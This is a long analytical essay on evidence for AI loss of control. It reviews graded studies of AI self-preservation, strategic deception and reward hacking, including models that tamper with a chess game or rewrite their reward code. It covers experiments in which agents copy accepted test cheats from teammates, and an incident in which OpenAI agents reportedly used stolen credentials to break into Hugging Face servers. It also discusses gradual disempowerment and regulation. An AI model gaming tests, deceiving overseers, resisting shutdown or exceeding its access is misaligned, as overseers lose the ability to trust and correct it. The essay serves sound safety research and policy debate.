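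Uuk and colleagues used published accounts of how an AI system might escape control by seeking power to identify eight properties that would help it do so. They looked for experiments on these properties up to August 2025 and chose 19 studies, favouring those that had influenced the debate. Some studies bear on several properties, so the review contains 25 ratings.

Each rating covers construct, content and external validity. As a driving test, a quiz on road signs would have poor construct validity because it doesn't measure driving. A test in an empty car park does measure driving, but its content validity is poor because it leaves out traffic. External validity is whether the result holds outside the test, and a careful drive beside an examiner may not predict how the same person drives alone.

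Three of the authors independently scored each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. Fixed rules then turned the three scores into a grade:

- A study with any "insufficient" score counts as speculative.
- A study with at least two "reasonable" scores and no "insufficient" one makes the property highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on what it found.
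- Any other study makes the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

A property gets an overall verdict of "highly" only if at least one study was graded "highly" and no study graded above "speculative" points the other way. If weak studies disagree in roughly equal numbers, the verdict is "speculative."

| Property | What it means | Ratings for | Ratings against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
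| Agency | Making and carrying out plans without step-by-step help | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself to other computers and keeping the copies running | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
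| Reward hacking | Scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Having and using knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Causing false beliefs in pursuit of some other aim | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

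There is far more evidence of strategic deception than of goal misgeneralisation, but both get the same verdict because weak studies aren't combined under the rules.

### How one study got its grade

Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues told AI models to win at chess against a much stronger program. Some of the models tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay their opponent. Uuk and colleagues scored this study as evidence of reward hacking:

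| Validity | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Insufficient | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Content | Caution | Caution | Caution | Caution |
| External | Caution | Insufficient | Caution | Caution |

The study is graded weakly plausible because it received one "reasonable" rating and two "caution" ratings. It would have been graded speculative if just one more rater had rejected either its construct validity or its external validity.

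The construct score also seems inconsistent with the review's own comments. Uuk and colleagues rated the study "reasonable" on this measure, but they complain that it defined its property imprecisely, and their scoring guide requires a precise definition for that rating. Lowering the score to "caution" would not have changed the grade.

The other study of reward hacking, by Carson Denison and colleagues, received the same grade. They trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In fewer than 1% of later trials, the models rewrote the code that calculated their reward, and further training did not eliminate this behaviour. Neither study shows how often such behaviour would appear without special prompting or training.

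All three raters agreed on 45 of the review's 75 scores. But nearly four in five of their individual ratings were "caution", so they would often have agreed by chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.24 on a standard measure that corrects for chance and 0.67 on one designed for lopsided scores. Because so many scores were in the middle, the review's rules were likely to produce a verdict beginning with "weakly".

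### What "weakly plausible" means

The verdict is a grade of the evidence, not a probability. Suppose three small trials suggest a new drug causes strokes. The evidence is weak, but the drug may still be very dangerous, and only a better trial can show whether it is. Uuk and colleagues didn't combine the eight verdicts into an overall chance of losing control, because nobody knows how the properties interact or whether a system with all of them would escape.

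A sensitivity check showed that the ratings depended on how strict the raters were. With stricter scoring, only strategic deception would still be weakly plausible. Situational awareness would become highly implausible and the other properties speculative. With more generous scoring, agency and strategic deception would become highly plausible, and the other six properties, including situational awareness, weakly plausible.

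Some of the weakness may be permanent. Tests of the most dangerous properties may never closely resemble real use, because responsible researchers won't release a dangerous system to see whether anyone can stop it. But this can't fully explain the lack of stronger verdicts, because under the review's rules a study can earn a "highly" grade with only a "caution" for external validity. Mary Phuong and colleagues did so with their finding that models failed tests of situational awareness. No study that found a dangerous property scored "reasonable" for both construct and content validity.

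Findings like that of Phuong and colleagues also date quickly. Later models can usually pass any test that an earlier model passed, but they may also pass tests that earlier models failed. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so its negative conclusion about situational awareness is the one most likely to be out of date. It also doesn't cover passive loss of control.

Three of the review's six authors, including all three raters, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. This gives them a reason to overstate the evidence, and choosing influential studies probably favoured alarming results. The review's cautious verdict suggests that neither problem distorted the findings much. Still, the scores are subjective and would be more convincing if outsiders replicated them.

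### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Uuk and colleagues concentrate on what AI systems can do. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sets out three conditions for active loss of control. An AI system must have the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and an opportunity to do so where it is deployed. If any condition is missing, people keep control. A very capable system could therefore be safe because it has no tendency to resist people, or because nobody has connected it to anything important.

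In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found only early signs of the capabilities AI systems would need to escape human control. In laboratory tests, some models had undermined simulated oversight or given false accounts of their actions, but usually they failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. Models could not reliably copy themselves to new computers, and the tasks they could finish alone were much shorter than those they can finish now.

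The two assessments differ most on situational awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues considered a study with a similar finding but graded it speculative, because the models might have seen the test questions in their training data. A model can recognise familiar questions without understanding its own situation. This distinction matters less for safety testing, because the results could be misleading whenever a model behaves differently in tests, however it recognises them.

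A harmful propensity could come from a person who deliberately directs a system to undermine control. Bengio and colleagues say a more common concern is misalignment, which can arise in two ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, training on people's feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a sensible reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. These experiments show that training can produce an aim nobody intended, but going to the wrong place in a game is very different from resisting human control.

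Opportunity depends on how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent that can rent cloud computers can try to copy itself in ways that a customer-service chatbot can't, even if both use the same model, so laboratory tests of the model alone can't measure opportunity. Companies choose how much opportunity to give their AI systems, and Bengio and colleagues warn that competition may push them to give more when safeguards are slow or expensive.

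Expert disagreement about loss of control is mostly about these conditions. Some experts think AI will never become capable enough to escape human control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think human extinction is plausible. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of February 2026 posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

### Breaking into a simulated company

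Cybersecurity tests have since produced much stronger evidence of capability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. An AI model had first beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company only in April.

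Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of the runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The conditions favoured the attackers. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and that no human team defended the network. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

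It also said that the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Another evaluator, Irregular, was more reserved. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could threaten real systems, but reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

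These tests provide no evidence about propensity, because people told the models to attack. They do suggest that capability can create opportunity, because most of the outside limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are software. A system that can break into a well-secured network might be able to gain access that its owner had refused it. The owner would then need barriers that the system could not break, or good evidence that it would not try.

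### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most safety tests examine one model at a time, although companies increasingly run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how agents influence one another. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, each a separate session of one of six commercial models. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

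Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. The honest options were to submit a correct program that failed the faulty test or to report the fault. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by having its program return the wrong answer whenever that test ran.

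In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs. An automatic checker labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted programs that cheated and rejected honest ones. The figures below come from several experiments, all with the same OpenAI model.

| Situation | Share of agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Shared record contained only honest work | 4% |
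| Shared record contained an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Agent saw a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| Network of 256 agents, no neighbour had cheated | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour had cheated | 44% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but rejected programs stayed in the record where other agents could read them, so catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading.

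In the networks, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. The share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Warnings worked much better before the checker had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so if the same cheat carried the "accepted" label.

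Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. About four fifths of all the agents ran on a single model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

Even so, the results show a gap in the usual evidence. Under the same rule against cheating, the same model was mostly honest alone but mostly dishonest in some teams. A company that tested it only by itself would have overestimated how honestly it would behave at work.

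### Goals or imitation

AI models can pursue a goal that someone gives them. GPT-6.2 Astra did original security research to break into the simulated company, which is hard to explain as repeating text. Researchers disagree about whether models also have goals that nobody gave them, or only imitate characters with such goals.

Uuk and colleagues cite Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, who in 2025 compared research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s. In one study, a chimpanzee called Nim seemed to form sentences in sign language. His trainer, Herbert Terrace, later studied films of him and found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers may similarly be reading human-like strategy into simpler behaviour.

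Language models have learned from a lot of fiction, including stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. If a test tells a model that its owners are about to replace it, the model may continue such a story. Uuk and colleagues accept that role-play or instruction-following could explain the results on self-preservation. In one study's scenario, a model could keep pursuing its assigned goal only by taking harmful action. Some models also reasoned about the organisation's interests rather than their own survival.

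That last detail is weaker evidence for imitation than it looks, because instrumental convergence predicts the same reasoning in a system that aims to help a company and calculates that the company will suffer without it.

In another study, models acted to protect their values much less often when researchers removed an explicit statement that training would change those values. This result fits both imitation and a real desire to keep those values, because the statement could have served either as a cue for imitation or as the information that the values were under threat.

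A better experiment would give a model two versions of the same dramatic story about its replacement, one of which adds that the replacement will finish the task equally well. A model that resists for the sake of the task should stop resisting in that version, while one that is acting out a story should behave much the same in both. This applies the causal test of agency to shutdown. The evidence for goals would be stronger still if the model adapted to obstacles that don't appear in familiar stories.

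Vaid ran experiments of this kind to test whether an accepted cheat leads other agents to cheat by showing them how or by suggesting that cheating is allowed. Showing agents a working cheat without any label raised the number who cheated from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Telling them only that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted had a larger effect, with 30 of 68 cheating, compared with 4 of 68 in a team that wasn't told this. Permission therefore seems to matter more, but knowing how to cheat matters too, since most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

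An agent determined to pass the tests by any means would have had little need for permission to cheat. The agents behaved more like newcomers learning what a group allows. But training rewards models for work that people approve of, so they may also have learned to seek approval, which would be a kind of goal. If so, it did not create a lasting habit of cheating. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

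A model that misbehaves by imitation can still do damage if it has access to a bank account. Its misbehaviour should be easier to prevent, because changing the cues would change what it does, whereas a system with a goal of its own would look for another route. If a model recognises tests, its behaviour alone may not show whether it is imitating or pursuing a goal, since it could behave well in every version of the experiment and differently in real use. Researchers would then need evidence from inside the model. Vaid made a small attempt to find some in an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, by measuring how closely its internal activity resembled its activity when it had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resemblance averaged 0.49 after the model saw a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 after it saw the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, so this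 is only a hint that the label worked as permission.

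## Losing control by handing over decisions

On the passive route to loss of control, people hand over decisions to AI systems, so the systems never have to resist anyone. Break-ins and cheating matter mainly for the active route.

### The argument step by step

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace and others, gives a short version of the argument. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will give them most decisions where competence matters. The systems will also manipulate situations so that they can make decisions nobody gave them. Once they make most decisions, humans will have lost control of the future, and that future will be bad by human standards.

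The passive argument doesn't need the part about manipulation. Without it, there are four steps:

1. AI makes some kind of decision better, faster or more cheaply than people.
2. Organisations that let AI decide outcompete those that don't.
3. People lose the ability to judge the decisions.
4. Taking the decisions back becomes too costly.

Suppose two insurers each handle 10,000 claims a day. One pays human assessors £10 per claim, while the other pays 10p for an AI system and saves £99,000 a day. The second insurer cuts its prices until its rival buys the same system. At first, experienced assessors check a sample of the decisions, and they can spot a bad one because they have settled thousands of claims themselves. After they retire, their successors have only ever watched the software. Each choice made sense when the insurers made it, but if one of them later finds that the system has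 been refusing valid claims, it would have to train hundreds of assessors and raise its prices while its rival did neither.

The second step isn't inevitable, because a law requiring human assessors at every insurer would remove the advantage, at least within one country. AI Impacts illustrates the third step with a comparison by Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He can't tell from interviews and references which applicants care about his interests and which only appear to. Even if he can legally dismiss the manager, he won't know when he should.

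The conclusion that handing over decisions would make the future bad needs a separate argument, because a good manager might serve a child's interests better than the child could.

### Why institutions have needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect a bad result from handing over decisions. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. They think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

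Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American economic output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can afford it because someone pays her to work too. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what those people want. People might still grow richer through shares or government payments while having less and less influence over what the economy does. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities.

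Culture depends on people to hold ideas and customs and pass them on. This has limited the harm any ideology can do, because one that destroys its believers soon has nobody left to spread it. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's stories could keep such an ideology going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the mild early example of Sydney, a moody, sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users published their conversations with Sydney, later models were trained on them, and even other companies' models now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. But people published those conversations, so the example shows AI helping an idea to spread, not replacing its human audience.

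States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can buy the loyalty of powerful groups and give less attention to everyone else. AI could supply a government with not only revenue but also administrators and police.

Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it still is one, so institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway never stopped taxing its citizens or relying on their work, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that needed neither their taxes nor their work.

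Fixing one of these systems can also put more strain on another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, the payments would protect people against lost wages but leave them dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its developer's intentions wouldn't be enough, because every AI could follow its instructions while society drifted away from what people want. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

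### Harari's takeover from within

People have already put the AI bureaucrats Harari describes inside banks, employers and universities, so the AIs don't have to seize these institutions. He told Gardels that the same applies to armies, where soldiers may still pull the trigger but AI will give the orders.

Harari thinks dictatorships will be the easiest governments for AI to capture. He argues that the Soviet economy failed partly because a few officials in one place couldn't process all the information they received. AI works better with more information, so it gives dictators a new reason to centralise decisions, but their AI systems will still make mistakes and nobody will be there to correct them. An AI system could capture a dictatorship by manipulating one person, which Harari compares to "stealing candy from a baby", whereas in a democracy it would have to win over ministers, judges,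 legislators and journalists, who watch one another.

That is a very confident forecast about something no AI system is known to have done. It also describes active loss of control, since the AI manipulates the ruler. A passive version is more plausible. A dictator who gets all his information from one system can only respond to the problems it reports, even if it isn't trying to manipulate him. Democracies could lose some of their advantage in the same way if their ministries, courts and newspapers all relied on the same few models.

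### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code that a colleague normally reads before they go in.

| Measure | Before the order | By April 2026 |
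|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a human reviewer commented on | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

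Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers' pull requests were no more likely to be reversals after they adopted AI. This might mean that automated reviewers do the job well, or that human review never caught many serious faults. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss problems that emerge slowly, such as code becoming hard to maintain. They also can't say exactly how much of the doubling AI caused, with estimates ranging from an increase of about 50% to the full doubling. The company had many new projects and no limit on AI spending, so most other companies would probably gain less.

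The study supports the first step of the argument and part of the third. Human reviewers looked less closely because they had more to review, not because they couldn't understand it. It doesn't support the fourth step, since the company still employs hundreds of programmers and could bring back human review if it accepted slower output.

Something similar seems to be happening in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses public code from 224 organisations and finds that human review declined as signs of automation increased. Review declined even for changes that showed no trace of AI, so reviewers may have less attention for all changes.

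### Maven and the school in Minab

Harari told Gardels in 2024 that he had heard conflicting accounts of how Israel used AI to find targets in Gaza. Some people told him that soldiers bombed whatever the system suggested after very little checking, while others said that analysts thoroughly reviewed each target. He didn't know whom to believe. The same question of how carefully people check the AI's targets has come up in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

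American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the system combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests targets, and lets staff plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. Anthropic's language model Claude summarises documents for it. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign against Iran hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, though planners had chosen many of the targets long before.

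One of the places hit that day was a girls' primary school at a Revolutionary Guard compound in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a United Nations mission that counted 157. According to Just Security, a preliminary American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible and traced the error to out-of-date target information. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

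What part AI played is disputed:

- **Human error.** Albergotti's sources said in March that the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that human analysts had missed signs of a school, including new walls and a separate entrance. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.
- **Ignored warnings.** The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the targeting software had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that the military ignored this for "expediency".
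- **A lost note.** An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because the military's systems weren't connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
- **A recommendation from Maven.** EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. It also quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes that a human made the final decision.

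Nearly all of these accounts could be true. A system could recommend a site from an old list and warn that the list was old, and a person could approve the strike anyway. In that case, a human would have been formally in charge but would not have done the checking that makes human approval worthwhile.

An internet search could have revealed the school, so the strike is poor evidence that AI's decisions are too difficult for people to follow. It is better evidence that haste is dangerous. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators get very little time to review targets. But people in a hurry also make fatal mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

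The military has since tightened its procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. This may help, because software can compare thousands of satellite images faster than people can, but it also hands part of the checking to AI, as the software company did. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of Maven's early use in Somalia, found no evidence that the system reduced harm to civilians.

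Fast targeting also didn't give American leaders control over the war. By July the commander of US forces in the region had reportedly told Washington that almost no listed targets were left, yet Iran was still fighting in November. Feldstein thinks leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory.

### Whether people will supervise the machines

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, predict that supervising it will become a growing share of human work, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to supervising machines. They argue that companies will pay for this supervision because badly controlled AI is bad for business. Driverless cars offer some support for this argument. Albergotti notes that a single accident led Uber to shut down its self-driving programme, and that a similar incident ended the San Francisco taxi service run by Cruise,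 which General Motors owned.

The developer study only partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. More people reviewed code and each had more to review, but the company still gave most of the extra checking to machines. If AI also becomes cheaper than people at supervision, employers will have the same reason to automate that work as any other. Narayanan and Kapoor count automatic monitoring as a form of control, and it can be, but someone still has to be able to tell whether the monitor works.

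Companies have the strongest reason to supervise AI when its failures are sudden and public, like a car crash. An insurer whose system wrongly refuses a few more claims each year may make more money, so it might not look hard for the fault.

### Taking decisions back

The Uber and Cruise cases show that people can reverse a handover, but it was easy then because human drivers were still doing nearly all the driving. It gets harder as people lose the skills to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss can begin before the machines are ready, because few people will train for a job they expect to disappear. A country could pay people to stay in practice, as airlines do when they have pilots practise flying by hand. But this costs money every year, and a rival that didn't do it would have an advantage until something went wrong.

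People may also resist long before then. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. The expectation of powerful AI could itself cause protests, political movements and conflict. Jedlička draws on a war historian's view that a technology makes new actions possible, but people decide whether to take them.

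This is a good reason to doubt that any smooth decline will happen as described, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes lose their force when an employer can replace the strikers with AI, and that a government with enough AI could predict unrest and stop it early. If they are right, resistance is most likely to succeed while employers and governments still need people.

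Another objection is that owners and voters would keep their legal powers. A board can dismiss a chief executive who defers to an AI system, and a parliament can ban the system. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these powers could remain in law while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. Cotra's eight-year-old likewise owns a company but relies on a hired adult to run it.

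The aftermath of Minab shows how legal power can fail and how it can still work. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that in July members of Congress called for the results of the inquiry. More than four months later, officials, not an AI system, were still keeping them secret. But voters could judge the war without the results, and O'Connor writes that even the president acknowledged the war had probably contributed to his party's defeat in the November elections.

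People already live with markets, tax systems and armies that nobody fully understands. AI Impacts's main argument against its own case is a related objection, that people already use software far better than they are at particular tasks and it hasn't generally disempowered them. In Chin and colleagues' terms, a company that can't follow how software schedules its deliveries has lost only a lower level of control, because it can still decide what to sell.

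But these institutions are full of people who notice when something goes wrong and can complain, leak documents or refuse an order. Existing software mostly does narrow jobs within organisations that people still run. Past experience is therefore reassuring about handing over some decisions, but much less so about handing over nearly all of them, along with the job of noticing mistakes.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the change with measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. A more direct check would be to switch the systems off for a few days. If a hospital can run for a weekend without its AI, even slowly, its staff can still take the decisions back.

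## Self-correcting institutions

Harari thinks countries will get AI wrong in ways nobody can foresee, so they need institutions that notice errors and fix them. In a video for Big Think, he defined a self-correcting mechanism as one that "allows an entity to identify and correct its own mistakes", and gave the example of a child learning to walk. A hospital could correct itself in this way if it switched off its AI for a weekend, discovered that nobody on duty could read a scan unaided, and sent its radiologists for training.

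### Institutions that expect to be wrong

The idea owes much to the philosopher Karl Popper. In the 1930s he argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it, and that science advances by looking for such observations. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he applied similar reasoning to politics. He thought it more useful to ask how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage than to ask who should rule, as philosophers had since Plato. He valued democracy mainly because it let people remove a government without bloodshed, whether or not they had chosen it wisely. He also recommended reforming society in small steps, because after a small change people can see what went wrong and undo it.

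*Nexus* contrasts institutions that look for their own errors with those that claim to be infallible. The American constitution, unlike the Ten Commandments, includes a procedure for amending it. Harari observes that when popes have apologised for past wrongs, they have tended to blame members of the Catholic Church and not the Church itself, which leaves its teaching authority intact. Science rewards people for proving their elders wrong. In 1982 the Israeli scientist Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a metal alloy that no crystal could have, according to the textbooks. The head of his research group asked him to leave the group, and the double Nobel laureate Linus Pauling ridiculed him for years. Other laboratories confirmed the result, and Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

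Science did correct itself, but it took years and depended on laboratories that Shechtman's critics did not run. Elections have a similar weakness when they are the only check on a government. Harari told Gardels that voters in Russia and Venezuela gave power to leaders who then wouldn't return it. A government that controls the courts and the news media can manipulate elections and keep holding them as a ritual. A country therefore needs several institutions that can correct mistakes and don't answer to one another. Somebody has to notice a mistake, be free to report it, and reach a person with the power to change course in time.

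### Harari's principles

*Nexus* offers four principles for democracies that use AI to collect and process information about their citizens. Benevolence means using what a system learns about people to help them, as a doctor does, not to manipulate them. Decentralisation means keeping records such as medical, police and insurance files separate, even if merging them would be more efficient. Mutuality means that if governments and companies watch citizens more closely, citizens must be able to watch them more closely too. Flexibility means leaving people room to change, so that a prediction about someone at 18 doesn't determine what she may do at 40.

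These principles are mainly about surveillance, and none of them covers what a government should do about a laboratory training a dangerous model. But two are relevant to correcting errors. Separate databases make it harder for one faulty system to harm someone everywhere at once, and mutuality would give outsiders the information they need to find the fault.

Harari told Big Think that he wanted unpredictable dangers handled by "living institutions staffed by the best human talent", with access to the best technology, rather than by "rigid regulation in advance". The history of the European Union's AI Act partly supports him. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, with rules based mostly on each system's intended use. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later and could be used for almost anything, so legislators had to add new duties for general-purpose models.

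But a rule written in advance has an advantage over a talented official's judgment, because everyone can read the rule and a court can enforce it. An agency free to respond to anything can also respond to political pressure. Most regulators combine fixed rules with discretion. A law sets the agency's powers and the procedure for using them, and the agency's staff decide the technical details and revise them as they learn.

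### Amodei's outline for a law

The most detailed recent attempt to turn such ideas into law comes from the head of a company it would regulate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for legislation on the most advanced models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises what most of them would involve:

- Companies would assess the risks of a model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it. They would disclose serious incidents.
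- Government agencies, or private testers with a government licence, would check models for dangers such as loss of control and help with biological weapons. The government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's, to check that safety practices work as described.
- A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would wait before using it to improve later models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend this.
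- An agency could hold back any model that passed a threshold of capability without safeguards to match.

Parekh points out that the powers to block training nearly amount to requiring a licence to train, which he considers the essay's most far-reaching idea.

Covering internal models matters because a model can do harm before it is sold. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. A law that required checks only before a product went on sale could miss an incident like this.

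Incident reporting works best when the people who made the mistake have a reason to admit it. American pilots can report their own errors to a confidential system that NASA runs. If a pilot broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will normally impose no penalty. The regulator gives up some penalties but learns about near misses that would otherwise go unreported. An AI company has less reason to be frank if each report helps its rivals or gives its critics grounds for a lawsuit.

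Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares the embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Such supervision can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, American supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had noticed many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them in time. Evaluators inside an AI company would need a quick way to reach someone who could stop the work.

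### What the company did without a law

Anthropic, Amodei's company, has adopted a weaker version of the plan. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build its successors, less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommends for everyone. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

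In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the delay Anthropic offers almost comically small. He supposes that after six more generations of models, nobody will be able to stop AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would delay that point by 84 days, and waiting 60 to 90 days would delay it by about 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

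Amodei replies in effect that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He also expects responsible companies to attract the best staff, which pushes rivals to copy them. That may work for precautions that are easy to adopt, but the gap between 14 and 60 days shows how far a company will go when its competitors don't have to follow. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Amodei draws the same conclusion, that only a legal requirement will make every company comply.

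On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would raise the limits only as they proved their safeguards worked. Parekh notes that the proposal includes no role for government and no means of enforcement, though OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. A company that pauses voluntarily can resume without outsiders' agreement.

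### The European duty to assess loss of control

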